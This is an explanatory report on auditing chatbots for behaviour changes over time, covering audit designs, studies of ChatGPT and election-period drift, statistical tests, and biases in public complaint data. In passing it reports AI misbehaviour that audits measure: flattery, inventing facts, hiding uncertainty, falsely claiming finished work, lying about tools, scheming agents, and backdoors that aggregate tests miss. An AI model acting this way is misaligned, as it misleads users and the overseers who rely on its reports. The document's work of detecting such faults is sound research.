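In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers applied the idea to jobs. They sent employers equally good résumés, each randomly assigned the name Emily or Lakisha, and counted the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way and described five designs. An audit for a behavioural regression can use any of the five, varying the date instead of the name.

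| Design | What it means for a chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit: read the algorithm | Read the weights, system prompt and filters | Companies seldom disclose them all, and reading them does not reveal how the model will answer |
| Noninvasive user audit: ask users what they saw | Collect conversations that users donate | People may ask different questions before and after a change |
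| Scraping audit: send repeated automatic requests | Send prompts through the API | The API can behave differently from the app |
| Sock puppet audit: let programs pose as users | Run scripted conversations from invented accounts | It may break the platform's terms or the law |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit: recruit people as testers | Ask many people to type the same prompt into their own accounts | It costs more, and the testers' saved memories and settings differ |

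Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much, since expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what Reddit's published ranking code did. Similarly, only testing the running bot could have shown how the line in Grok's published prompt about politically incorrect claims affected its replies.

They thought recruiting human testers was the most promising design, largely because US computer-crime law could treat automated requests as unauthorised access. A group of human testers is also more likely to encounter a chatbot update that only some users receive. If a company gives a new version to 5% of its users, an auditor with one account will probably never see it, while a group of 100 volunteers has a 99% chance of including someone who does.

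### Audits that begin with users

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 cases in which users investigated an algorithm. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's cropping software showed only the researcher. Other users tried their own pictures and posted both confirmations and counterexamples. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people were using it in ways the company had not anticipated.

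Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four phases. Someone notices a problem, others become aware of it, people form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Chatbot users already do the first two on X and Reddit. Testing is harder for them than it was for Twitter's users, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time and people are more likely to post the answer that supports the complaint.

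In another case, guests suspected that Booking.com's software was inflating hotel ratings. A researcher who had noticed the problem as a user later ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence. The same order would work well for chatbots, with users raising suspicions and an auditor checking them.

### Turning a complaint into a controlled test

Suppose users post screenshots of a chatbot arguing for rent control and say it used to present both sides. An auditor could test this claim as follows.

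1. Extract the prompts. The auditor copies the questions from the posts, with the earlier turns wherever a share link shows them, and writes several new versions of each. Even an unchanged model will usually give milder answers than the screenshots show, because people post the most striking ones.
2. Fix the question and the measure in advance. The question might be whether the share of answers favouring rent control has risen by at least five percentage points since 1 June. The auditor also decides how to score an answer and how many prompts a change of that size requires. Someone who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that has moved.
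3. Use several fresh accounts or temporary chats, so that saved memories do not affect the answers.
4. Repeat each prompt. Differences between repeats on the same day show how much variation to expect when nothing has changed, and it can be large. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites an audit of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, new chats gave answers of differing accuracy.
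5. Randomise the order of the questions, since earlier items in a list can affect how a model answers later ones. If the old version is still available, the auditor alternates between the two, so that a busy server affects both.
6. Run an unaffected model as a control. An open-weight model on the auditor's own computer gets the same prompts, and its answers go through the same scoring.
7. Keep a dated baseline. The auditor saves every answer in full, with the date, the displayed name of the model and all visible settings.

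The control matters because the auditor's own tools can change too. Suppose the share of answers favouring rent control rises from 40% to 55% for the chatbot, and from 41% to 49% for the control. The control's weights are the same as before, so its rise of eight points probably comes from the scoring, perhaps because a company has updated the LLM judge. The estimated change in the chatbot is then

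(55 − 40) − (49 − 41) = 7 percentage points

An auditor who has kept all the answers can also have one judge score the old and new ones together in shuffled order, which removes this problem.

An auditor needs a baseline collected before the model changes, because researchers usually can't find out how a model would have answered a month ago. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore recommends questioning models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics. *ChatLog* (2023) was an early attempt at this, a growing record of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks.

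### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, had a baseline only because OpenAI still offered the March versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API after releasing the June ones. They gave both versions the same tasks, and GPT-4's results differed greatly:

| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
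| Write a program that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs, after removing any text that was not code | 52% | 70% |
| Research a question in several steps, as part of an agent | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Answer medical exam questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Answer sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Give an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |

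Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the study measured changes in behaviour and gave no evidence of lost ability, though people who thought GPT-4 had become worse took it as proof. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered. The revised paper includes results with the marks removed, where the June version did better than the earlier one.

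Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the mathematics test in the first version of the study used 500 numbers that were all prime. A model that called every number prime would have scored 100%, and one that called every number composite would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

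Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still did much better. The two teams probably disagreed because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have one. The March version wrote out its steps and could often spot these small factors, for example by noting that a number was even. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version.

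When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap therefore came from whether the model worked through the problem before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this was not evidence that the model had lost an ability. They also pointed out that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much, because prompts and programs that relied on the old behaviour stop working.

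The opinion survey is the part most relevant to value shifts. GPT-4 mostly stopped giving opinions, which some users would call a regression and others an improvement. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

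### Twelve models during an election

Chen and colleagues compared two labelled versions, so they knew when any change would have happened. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) looked for changes without knowing when they would occur. They wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and put each one, in 22 forms, to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The study cost about $33,500, plus free credits from two of the companies that provided the models.

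One audit, run during an election campaign, used three types of question to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some questions had answers that should have stayed the same throughout the campaign, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. Others, such as who would win, had answers that could reasonably change with the news. A further 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge had nothing to do with the election. Eight of the models also had no internet access, so campaign news could not reach them unless a company updated them.

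The researchers used an embedding model to turn each answer into numbers, as PuLSE does with posts, and measured how far it lay from the average answer to the same question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is one day's answer and v is the average over the whole period. A distance of 0 means the two point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. If a company replaces a model and the new one answers differently, the distances jump and stay at their new level, forming a step on a graph.

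Cen and colleagues found abrupt changes in the models' responses on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. They could explain only the last, which appeared in GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced the May version with the August one. The differences were often slight. For example, before 3 September Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its reply to a question about vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was not possible, but afterwards it began with an apology.

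The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. This is odd, because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors and the researchers had requested fixed versions of two of the Claude models. The Perplexity model also changed that day, so the researchers may have been editing their own software, and an edit that altered the prompts or settings could have affected several models together. This is only a guess. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no such step, though its answers varied more from day to day, which could have hidden a small one. A control model on the researchers' own computer would have helped, because a step in its answers would have suggested that their software was the cause.

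The study could also have missed real changes because the researchers cut off answers after 128 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money. The models with internet access often used up these tokens restating the question, so their answers looked more alike than the full answers would have.

Cen and colleagues questioned the models through APIs because chatbots limited the number of messages and adapted to past chats. Avoiding both problems would have required new accounts every day. Kirgis and colleagues later found large differences between ChatGPT's website and API, so the API results may not match what voters saw.

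### Three changes in thirty days

From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev used the ordinary chat apps to question five configurations twice a day: Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each configuration scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. It also gave its confidence and a short comment. Every run used a new temporary chat.

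Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the order of the items, which he shuffled daily but kept the same for both runs on a given day. Shuffling before every run would have shown how much of it was due to the order.

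Three services changed during the month. The table gives the results for Mistral and Opus 5 on the presidential actions. For Opus 5, it compares five unusual days between 15 and 21 September with the four other days before 22 September.

| Service | Measure | Earlier or ordinary days | After the change or on unusual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Average score, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
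| Mistral | Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Mistral | Characters per comment | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Mistral | Distance from the other chatbots' average score | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Average score, ignoring the sign | 2.80 | 2.04 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Share of actions scored zero | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Average score, ignoring the sign | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Share of actions scored zero | 2.5% | 14.3% |

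Mistral's answers changed on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The only visible sign that day was a new name for the private chat mode. A separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. Mistral had announced the new app but did not say which model it used. The company was moving users over in phases, so for a time two people asking the same question could have received answers from different systems.

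The change in Opus 5 was even harder to notice. On the unusual days, it judged all four administrations more neutrally, and about twice as many of its comments included words such as "uncertain" or "contested". The comments were not longer than usual, and the model still gave the same training cutoff date when Vasilyev asked for it. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know what caused the change. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

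If this move towards neutrality was unwanted, it was a brief value shift. Few users would have noticed, because a chatbot sounds reasonable when it calls the effect of a tax law uncertain.

### How a permutation test works

The third change was in Claude Sonnet 5. Vasilyev asked it every day when its training data ended, and it answered "August 2026" on six days and "January 2026" on 23. He excluded one other day, when it gave both answers. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on the August days and 71.0 on the January days.

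A permutation test estimates how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. If the reported date had nothing to do with the comments, any six of the 29 days could just as easily have been the August days. The test therefore goes through every possible choice of six days and counts how many produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

The method is easier to follow with an invented case of only five days:

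| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported date | August | August | January | January | January |
| Average comment length | 84 | 81 | 72 | 70 | 74 |

The August days average 82.5 and the others 72, a gap of 10.5. There are ten ways to choose two days out of five, and only the August pair gives a gap that large. The p-value, the probability of such a gap by chance alone, is therefore 1/10. This is weak evidence, but it is the smallest p-value five days can give.

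With six days out of 29, the number of possible choices is

29! / (6! × 23!) = 475,020

For comment length, the p-value was below 0.0001, so fewer than 48 of these choices gave a gap as large as the real one. Sonnet also rated the reforms as less beneficial on the August days, with an average score of 3.41 instead of 3.67. The p-value for that difference was 0.0004, so about 190 choices gave a gap as large.

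The test assumes that any six days were equally likely to be the August days, but the real ones fell close together, on days 6 to 9, 11 and 12. If comment length drifted gradually during the month, neighbouring days would resemble each other, and the p-values would be too small. A stricter test would keep the pattern of days and shift it along the calendar, but that allows only about 30 positions, so its p-value could not fall much below 0.03. The strongest evidence against a gradual drift is that Sonnet's comments returned to their usual length for one day, day 10, when it reported January again.

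Vasilyev could not test Opus 5 in the same way, because he had picked the five days for being unusual. The five most extreme days in any month will differ from the rest, even if nothing has happened. Instead, he compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onwards. The first group included four ordinary days, which diluted the effect, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. This is good evidence, though weaker than if he had chosen the date before seeing the results.

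### A slow drift over 36 weeks

A month is too short to reveal a gradual change. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same political questions, based on real changes in regulation, every week for 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev's summary, they found a small drift to the right, often at the time of new releases, along with more hedging.

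Comparing each week with the one before could easily miss such a slow drift, so an auditor has to compare each week with a fixed baseline. Most studies place chatbots left of centre, so a small move to the right may have brought them closer to the centre.

### A test that tolerates small differences

In the betting test that Richter and colleagues built, the auditor decides in advance how much change to allow. The auditor first records how the original version answers a set of prompts and scores each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity. Later, the auditor puts the same prompts to the current version, one at a time, and checks this claim:

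distance between the old and new scores ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance. To measure the distance, a small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns to give higher numbers to the old version's answers, and the distance is the largest average gap between the two versions that such a network can produce.

The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

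(1 + φ(old answer) − φ(new answer)) / e^ε

The auditor declares a change when the stake reaches 20, as in other anytime-valid tests with a 5% limit on false alarms. A higher tolerance shrinks the stake a little at every step, so reaching 20 takes more evidence.

Suppose the network gives every old answer 0.05 and every new one −0.05. With no tolerance, the stake grows by 10% per prompt and reaches 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance ε of 0.0038 it takes 33 prompts, and with ε at 0.076 it takes 156. With ε at 0.1, the stake would shrink and the auditor would never raise an alarm. Real answers vary much more, so real tests need more prompts.

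The two smaller tolerances come from Richter and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3, an open model. Changing only the model's randomness settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, so an auditor could treat any distance up to that as harmless. The distance to a version tuned to refuse fewer requests was 0.076.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 further on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its answers became more toxic each time. The largest increase followed training on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and was greater than the increase in the version tuned to refuse less. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every repetition, using up to 4,000 answers. A developer could run a test like this after each round of training to check for unintended side effects.

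The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which is feasible for toxicity but, according to Richter and colleagues, much harder for deception and hallucination. Because the test detects changes across a whole set of prompts, it can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. An outside auditor who saved answers from the old version will eventually run out of prompts, because the guarantee against false alarms assumes new prompts at each step.

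### What an audit cannot find out

Like an offline evaluation, an audit can only detect changes in the behaviour it tests. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. After release, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

If nobody saved the old answers, an auditor has few substitutes. Companies may still offer an older version through an API, but AI Snake Oil noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. Dated share links and chat datasets preserve some old answers to users' own questions, and an auditor can ask the current model the same questions. But the old answers may have depended on memories or settings that these records do not include.

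Audits can narrow down the cause of a change without identifying it. Both effort settings of Opus 5 changed together, so Vasilyev could infer that the cause lay in something they shared. That could be the weights, an unpublished instruction, the serving software or something else. Sending more prompts in October could not have distinguished between these, because the service had already returned to normal. Anthropic's deployment records for those five days might show which it was.

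## Whose conversations become public, and how does that distort the picture?

Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers for a few days in September 2026, and Vasilyev noticed only because he was already asking it the same questions twice a day. Other auditors choose what to test based on people's complaints, which depend on who uses a model and what those users do with their conversations, as well as on how the model behaves.

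### Five filters between a conversation and a count

A faulty answer has to pass five filters before an observer counts it. Someone must use the model in a way that can bring out the fault. That person must be one of the few who post, and must think this exchange worth posting. The observer's search terms must then match the post, and the post must still be online. The count is a product of these factors:

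observed posts = N × f × P × W × C × S

- N is the number of conversations in which the fault could occur.
- f is the share of them in which the model commits it.
- P is the share of those failures that happen to people who post on the platform.
- W is the share that these people think worth posting, and do post.
- C is the share of the posts that the search terms catch.
- S is the share that survives deletion and the platform's rules.

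Only f describes the model. In an invented example, users tell a chatbot about a risky plan 2 million times a day, and it praises the plan in 5% of cases.

| Stage | At first | Readiness to post doubles | Failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about a risky plan | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The chatbot praises the plan | 100,000 (5%) | 100,000 (5%) | 200,000 (10%) |
| The user is someone who posts | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) | 4,000 (2%) |
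| The user posts the exchange | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (5%) |
| The search terms catch the post | 40 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| The post is still online | 30 (75%) | 60 (75%) | 60 (75%) |

An observer who sees the daily count rise from 30 to 60 can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or people became more willing to post. Small changes also multiply, so if N, P, W, C and S each rise by 15%, the count doubles even though the model has not changed.

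### Who uses the model

About 80% of ChatGPT's users were men when it launched in 2022, and most are now women, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI economists and academics (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), found faster growth in lower-income countries.

New users can change the mix of tasks in a set of conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The share in which people asked it to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed their habits very little, so most of the shift came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently. A fault that appears only in response to these writing requests would have become almost twice as common, even if the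 model had stayed the same.

People in different countries also use chatbots for different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Religious questions were a distinct use in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English was another in Pakistan. If ChatGPT began to favour one side in religious disputes, users in those two countries might encounter the change long before anyone mentioned it on an English-language forum.

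### Who posts

Dai and colleagues collected three years of posts from r/ChatGPT, written by 89,346 people. That is about one person for every 7,800 of the 700 million who were using ChatGPT each week in mid-2025. Earlier research they cite found that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Posting is spread across many people, with about half of each day's posts coming from people posting there for the first time and only 32 people posting more than 50 times. A rise in complaints there can therefore reflect many separate experiences, though mostly those of one kind of user.

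The number of posts has not grown with the number of subscribers. Some newer users must be posting less, or earlier ones must have stopped. A steady number of complaints could therefore hide a growing number of failures.

X has a different bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect its users to over-represent technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and to under-represent people who use AI in healthcare, education or government. They add that confidentiality may prevent employees from publishing transcripts. For example, a nurse could hardly post patient notes to show that a note-writing tool had started to play down patients' pain.

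### What seems worth posting

People tend to post about what is new to them or stirs strong feelings, as Dai and colleagues note from earlier studies of social media. What is new to them changes with experience. In January 2023, 61% of requests for help on r/ChatGPT were about how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance, and 17% were about it not working as expected. By November 2025, the figures were 26% and 32%. ChatGPT may have failed more often, but by then its users also had firmer expectations that it could fail to meet.

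Comparing the ShareGPT and WildChat datasets gives a rough idea of what people leave out when they choose what to share. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension, while WildChat recorded every conversation with a free chatbot service. Zhao, Ren and colleagues report in *WildChat* (2024) that 92% of the messages in ShareGPT were in English, compared with 53% in WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.16% of users' messages in ShareGPT and 6.05% in WildChat, mostly for sexual content. This contrast may exaggerate the effect of choice because, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out, a free service that needs no account may attract such requests.

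Funny and shocking failures spread widely, but people rarely post about several serious kinds, in some cases because they don't notice them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 300 users for moments when ChatGPT suggested where the conversation should go next. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with the most noticeable rise after GPT-4o's release. This is a large change in who steers the conversation, but a single suggestion, such as an offer to draw up a meal plan, gives users no reason to post about it.

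A user may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Someone who asks whether a symptom is serious can't easily tell that the reassurance they got was wrong. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers judge health conversations from donated histories, so that detection does not depend on the patient.

Users who enjoy flattery are more likely to post praise than complaints. Among r/ChatGPT posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, 20% described how it had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Many of these users may have received good support, but others may have been told they were right about everything. A search for complaints would miss both groups.

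Conversations about private distress are probably the largest gap in public traces. Posts about therapy mentioned privacy worries more than twice as often as the average post, and the people who worry most presumably do not post at all.

### What searches find and platforms keep

Keyword searches can produce misleading trends when people's vocabulary changes. Dai and colleagues found that r/ChatGPT's members gradually stopped calling ChatGPT a "bot" or "chatbot". Among the posts that still used these words, the share about chatbots' psychological effects rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. A search for "chatbot" would have exaggerated the growth in concern, because much of the rise came from people no longer using the word in ordinary remarks. Psychological effects were not a major topic on the forum as a whole.

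Filters meant to remove junk can also remove early warnings. Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments as probable spam. This is sensible for a study of long trends, but the first person to describe a new fault may get no reply. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for expressions of alarm such as "yikes", and a search for English words like this will miss most complaints in Urdu or Portuguese.

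Finally, the r/ChatGPT study excludes posts that users deleted or moderators removed, and people who posted about a crisis may be especially likely to regret it and delete the post. Forum rules also affect what people post. Posts in which members shared their own projects declined, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to a change in the forum's policy in mid-2024. An observer who didn't know about that change might have concluded that people had stopped building things with ChatGPT.

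### Why 1.9% of messages can produce 30.5% of complaints

Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 posted on r/ChatGPT in the week after its release. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment, compared with 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' usage study. That study used a representative sample from a collection that OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts at 1.5 million conversations.

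The two percentages answer different questions. One describes what people type, and the other describes who was upset when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. If the two studies' categories matched exactly, emotional messages would have produced about 23 times as many complaints each as other messages:

(30.5 / 1.9) / (69.5 / 98.1) ≈ 23

That is plausible, because OpenAI had taken away the model these users were attached to, while someone who used GPT-4o to rewrite emails could do the same with GPT-5. The factor would differ after another update. If OpenAI had released a model that wrote faulty code, for example, programmers would have supplied most of the complaints.

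Neither percentage is a share of users. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and 20 of them each confide in the chatbot in ten of their messages. Then 2% of the messages are emotional, even though 20% of the people rely on the chatbot for support. A count of emotional messages would also miss that someone can be attached to a model's personality while asking it about recipes.

The 1.9% and the 30.5% both depend on what was counted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified whole conversations by whether the user was mainly asking, delegating a task or expressing themselves. Expression grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries. That growth does not contradict the 1.9%, because expression is a much broader category than emotional support and their participants were paid crowdworkers. On r/ChatGPT, the 30.5% is a share of complaints only. The same 406 posts made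 up 8.3% of everything people posted there that week.

### Testing new models on WildChat's old conversations

Bias in who talks to a chatbot matters less when researchers use the conversations to test a new model. WildChat provides the best evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Users had to agree to have their conversations published, then confirm that agreement. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the service recorded just over a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

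WildChat keeps conversations whether or not anyone found the answers remarkable, so its dated records can reveal a change in the model. In April and May 2023, moderation tools flagged the chatbot's messages as toxic more often than the users' messages. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's update of 27 June. Milder requests alone probably don't explain the fall, because the chatbot's rate also dropped below the users' rate.

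WildChat's users were far from typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved fiction, much of it from a small number of heavy users. One person revised a story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations. In Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, writing text grew to 55.3% of tasks in WildChat, compared with 11.6% in Bing Copilot. Bing Copilot is attached to a search engine, so it isn't typical either, but the gap is large enough to matter.

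In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll at OpenAI tested whether such conversations could still predict how often current models fail. They took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five models write a new final answer to each: o3 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the answers in 19 categories. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate, self-harm and encouragement of emotional reliance, and eight covered misconduct, such as inventing facts, hiding uncertainty or claiming to have finished work. They compared the results with rates from roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations per model.

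The predictions were rough but useful. For the three newest models, they were off by a factor of about three or less on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If a failure occurred in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the estimate from WildChat would nearly always fall between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. In a similar test on the three newest models, Williams and colleagues measured an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations.

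An outsider looking for a regression mainly needs to know which version of a model is worse. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models in each category, once by their WildChat results and once by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swapping the first and third of five models gives 0.6, so the rankings were often similar but seldom identical. In Williams and colleagues' test, comparing two models on WildChat data correctly identified the better one 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so one such comparison is weak evidence that an update made a model worse.

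The method also detected a fault specific to GPT-5.1, its habit of using web search as a calculator. The habit appeared in the WildChat answers at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations came from models without this habit.

For six kinds of misconduct related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat offers few opportunities for such failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but predictions of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

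They also gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. OpenAI's models did the grading, which could have favoured OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that both methods may mainly measure common faults, in which case we can infer little from the agreement about rare and dangerous ones.

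These results support using old public prompts to test a new model. The researchers chose the conversations without looking at how the new models would answer, and they graded every answer. On Reddit and X, by contrast, people choose what to post largely because of the answer. In the formula, P, W, C and S do not affect the WildChat test, and only the mix of conversations can distort it. The test's success therefore doesn't justify treating the share of complaints about a fault as the fault's real frequency.

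### Ways to reduce the bias

The easiest correction is to use a comparison series, dividing the growth in posts about a fault by the growth in similar posts about something else. In Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data, scheming incidents rose 4.9-fold while screened posts rose 1.7-fold, which leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold to explain. The division removes any growth that the two series share, such as growth from more people on X talking about AI. It doesn't help if people have become more willing to post about disobedient agents in particular.

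Percentages of all posts have a similar weakness. If 10 of 100 daily posts are about flattery, and that number doubles to 20 while a product launch adds 600 posts about other subjects, the share about flattery falls from 10% to under 3%. Anyone who reports a percentage should therefore report the count as well.

Reweighting corrects for known differences between a sample and the population. Suppose men supply 80% of a sample's conversations but only half of all use, and a fault appears in 4% of men's conversations and 8% of women's. The raw rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%, and the corrected rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 6%. The weights have to be updated as the mix of users changes, and they can't correct for people who post only when something goes wrong. If every transcript on a forum shows a failure, the estimated failure rate will be 100% whatever the weights.

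How a study weights projects also determines what its sample represents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) draws on SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of coding sessions. A random sample of 100 suitable sessions would have included about 31 from a single project. The researchers instead took sessions from each project in turn, up to four per project, so the sample covered 41 projects. This keeps one team's habits from dominating the result, but the failure rate then describes the average project more than the average session.

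A fixed panel follows the same people over time, so newcomers can't cause an apparent change in the model, but it is difficult to keep together. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the first study and donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 (15% of the original group) later sent histories for a second study. People who had been hurt or embarrassed by a conversation may have been among the first to leave.

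Panels are also small. The 300 people in Karnam and colleagues' study had 138,231 conversations in about 38 months, about 3,600 a month. At that rate, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take about a week of conversations on each side of an update. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% would take almost two years on each side. Both estimates are optimistic because conversations by the same person resemble one another.

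In data donation, people hand over their complete histories instead of choosing which conversations to post. Karnam and colleagues paid people in the United States and four European countries $5 each for their conversations, which the participants obtained through the right of access in European data protection law. The participants had held most of these conversations before they heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users knew in advance that others would read what they wrote. The files also record when each exchange took place and which model answered, so auditors can use donated histories to find old answers they didn't think to save.

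Donors are still volunteers. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and 61% of their donors were men. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) agreed that they could not have their histories deleted later, because the researchers protected their identities by keeping no link between each person and their data. Most donation studies are also slow. Karnam and colleagues collected histories for about six months, whereas catching a bad update quickly would require a panel whose members donated every week.

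Searching several platforms helps because their biases differ. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub to X. If programmers on GitHub and people discussing their health on Reddit both report that a model has become too agreeable, the habits of one community probably don't explain it. The reports must be independent, though, because a popular screenshot can reach every platform within a day.

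Newer datasets could fill WildChat's largest gap, its lack of agents' work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines an early version of SWE-chat with another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The much larger *AgentLogs* collection comes from public projects on GitHub, so it needed no volunteers but leaves out companies' private projects.

More recent data can be worse. The latest version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis because thousands of nearly identical automated prompts had flooded the service. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check new public datasets against their private records, as they did with WildChat. Until a company does this for coding-agent logs, outsiders who use them to predict failure rates won't know whether their estimates are wrong by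 a factor of three or a hundred.

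## What can developers see that outsiders cannot, and where are their tests blind?

A company that runs a chatbot can check an estimated failure rate against its own logs and test a new version before anyone outside the company uses it. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have both released changes that passed their tests and then drew justified complaints from users.

### What a company's own records contain

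Developers can look up which model version, system prompt and settings produced an answer, so they can tell whether two users who disagree about a change were using different versions. Their logs also include conversations that users never posted, so they can count good answers as well as bad ones and calculate the rate of bad answers.

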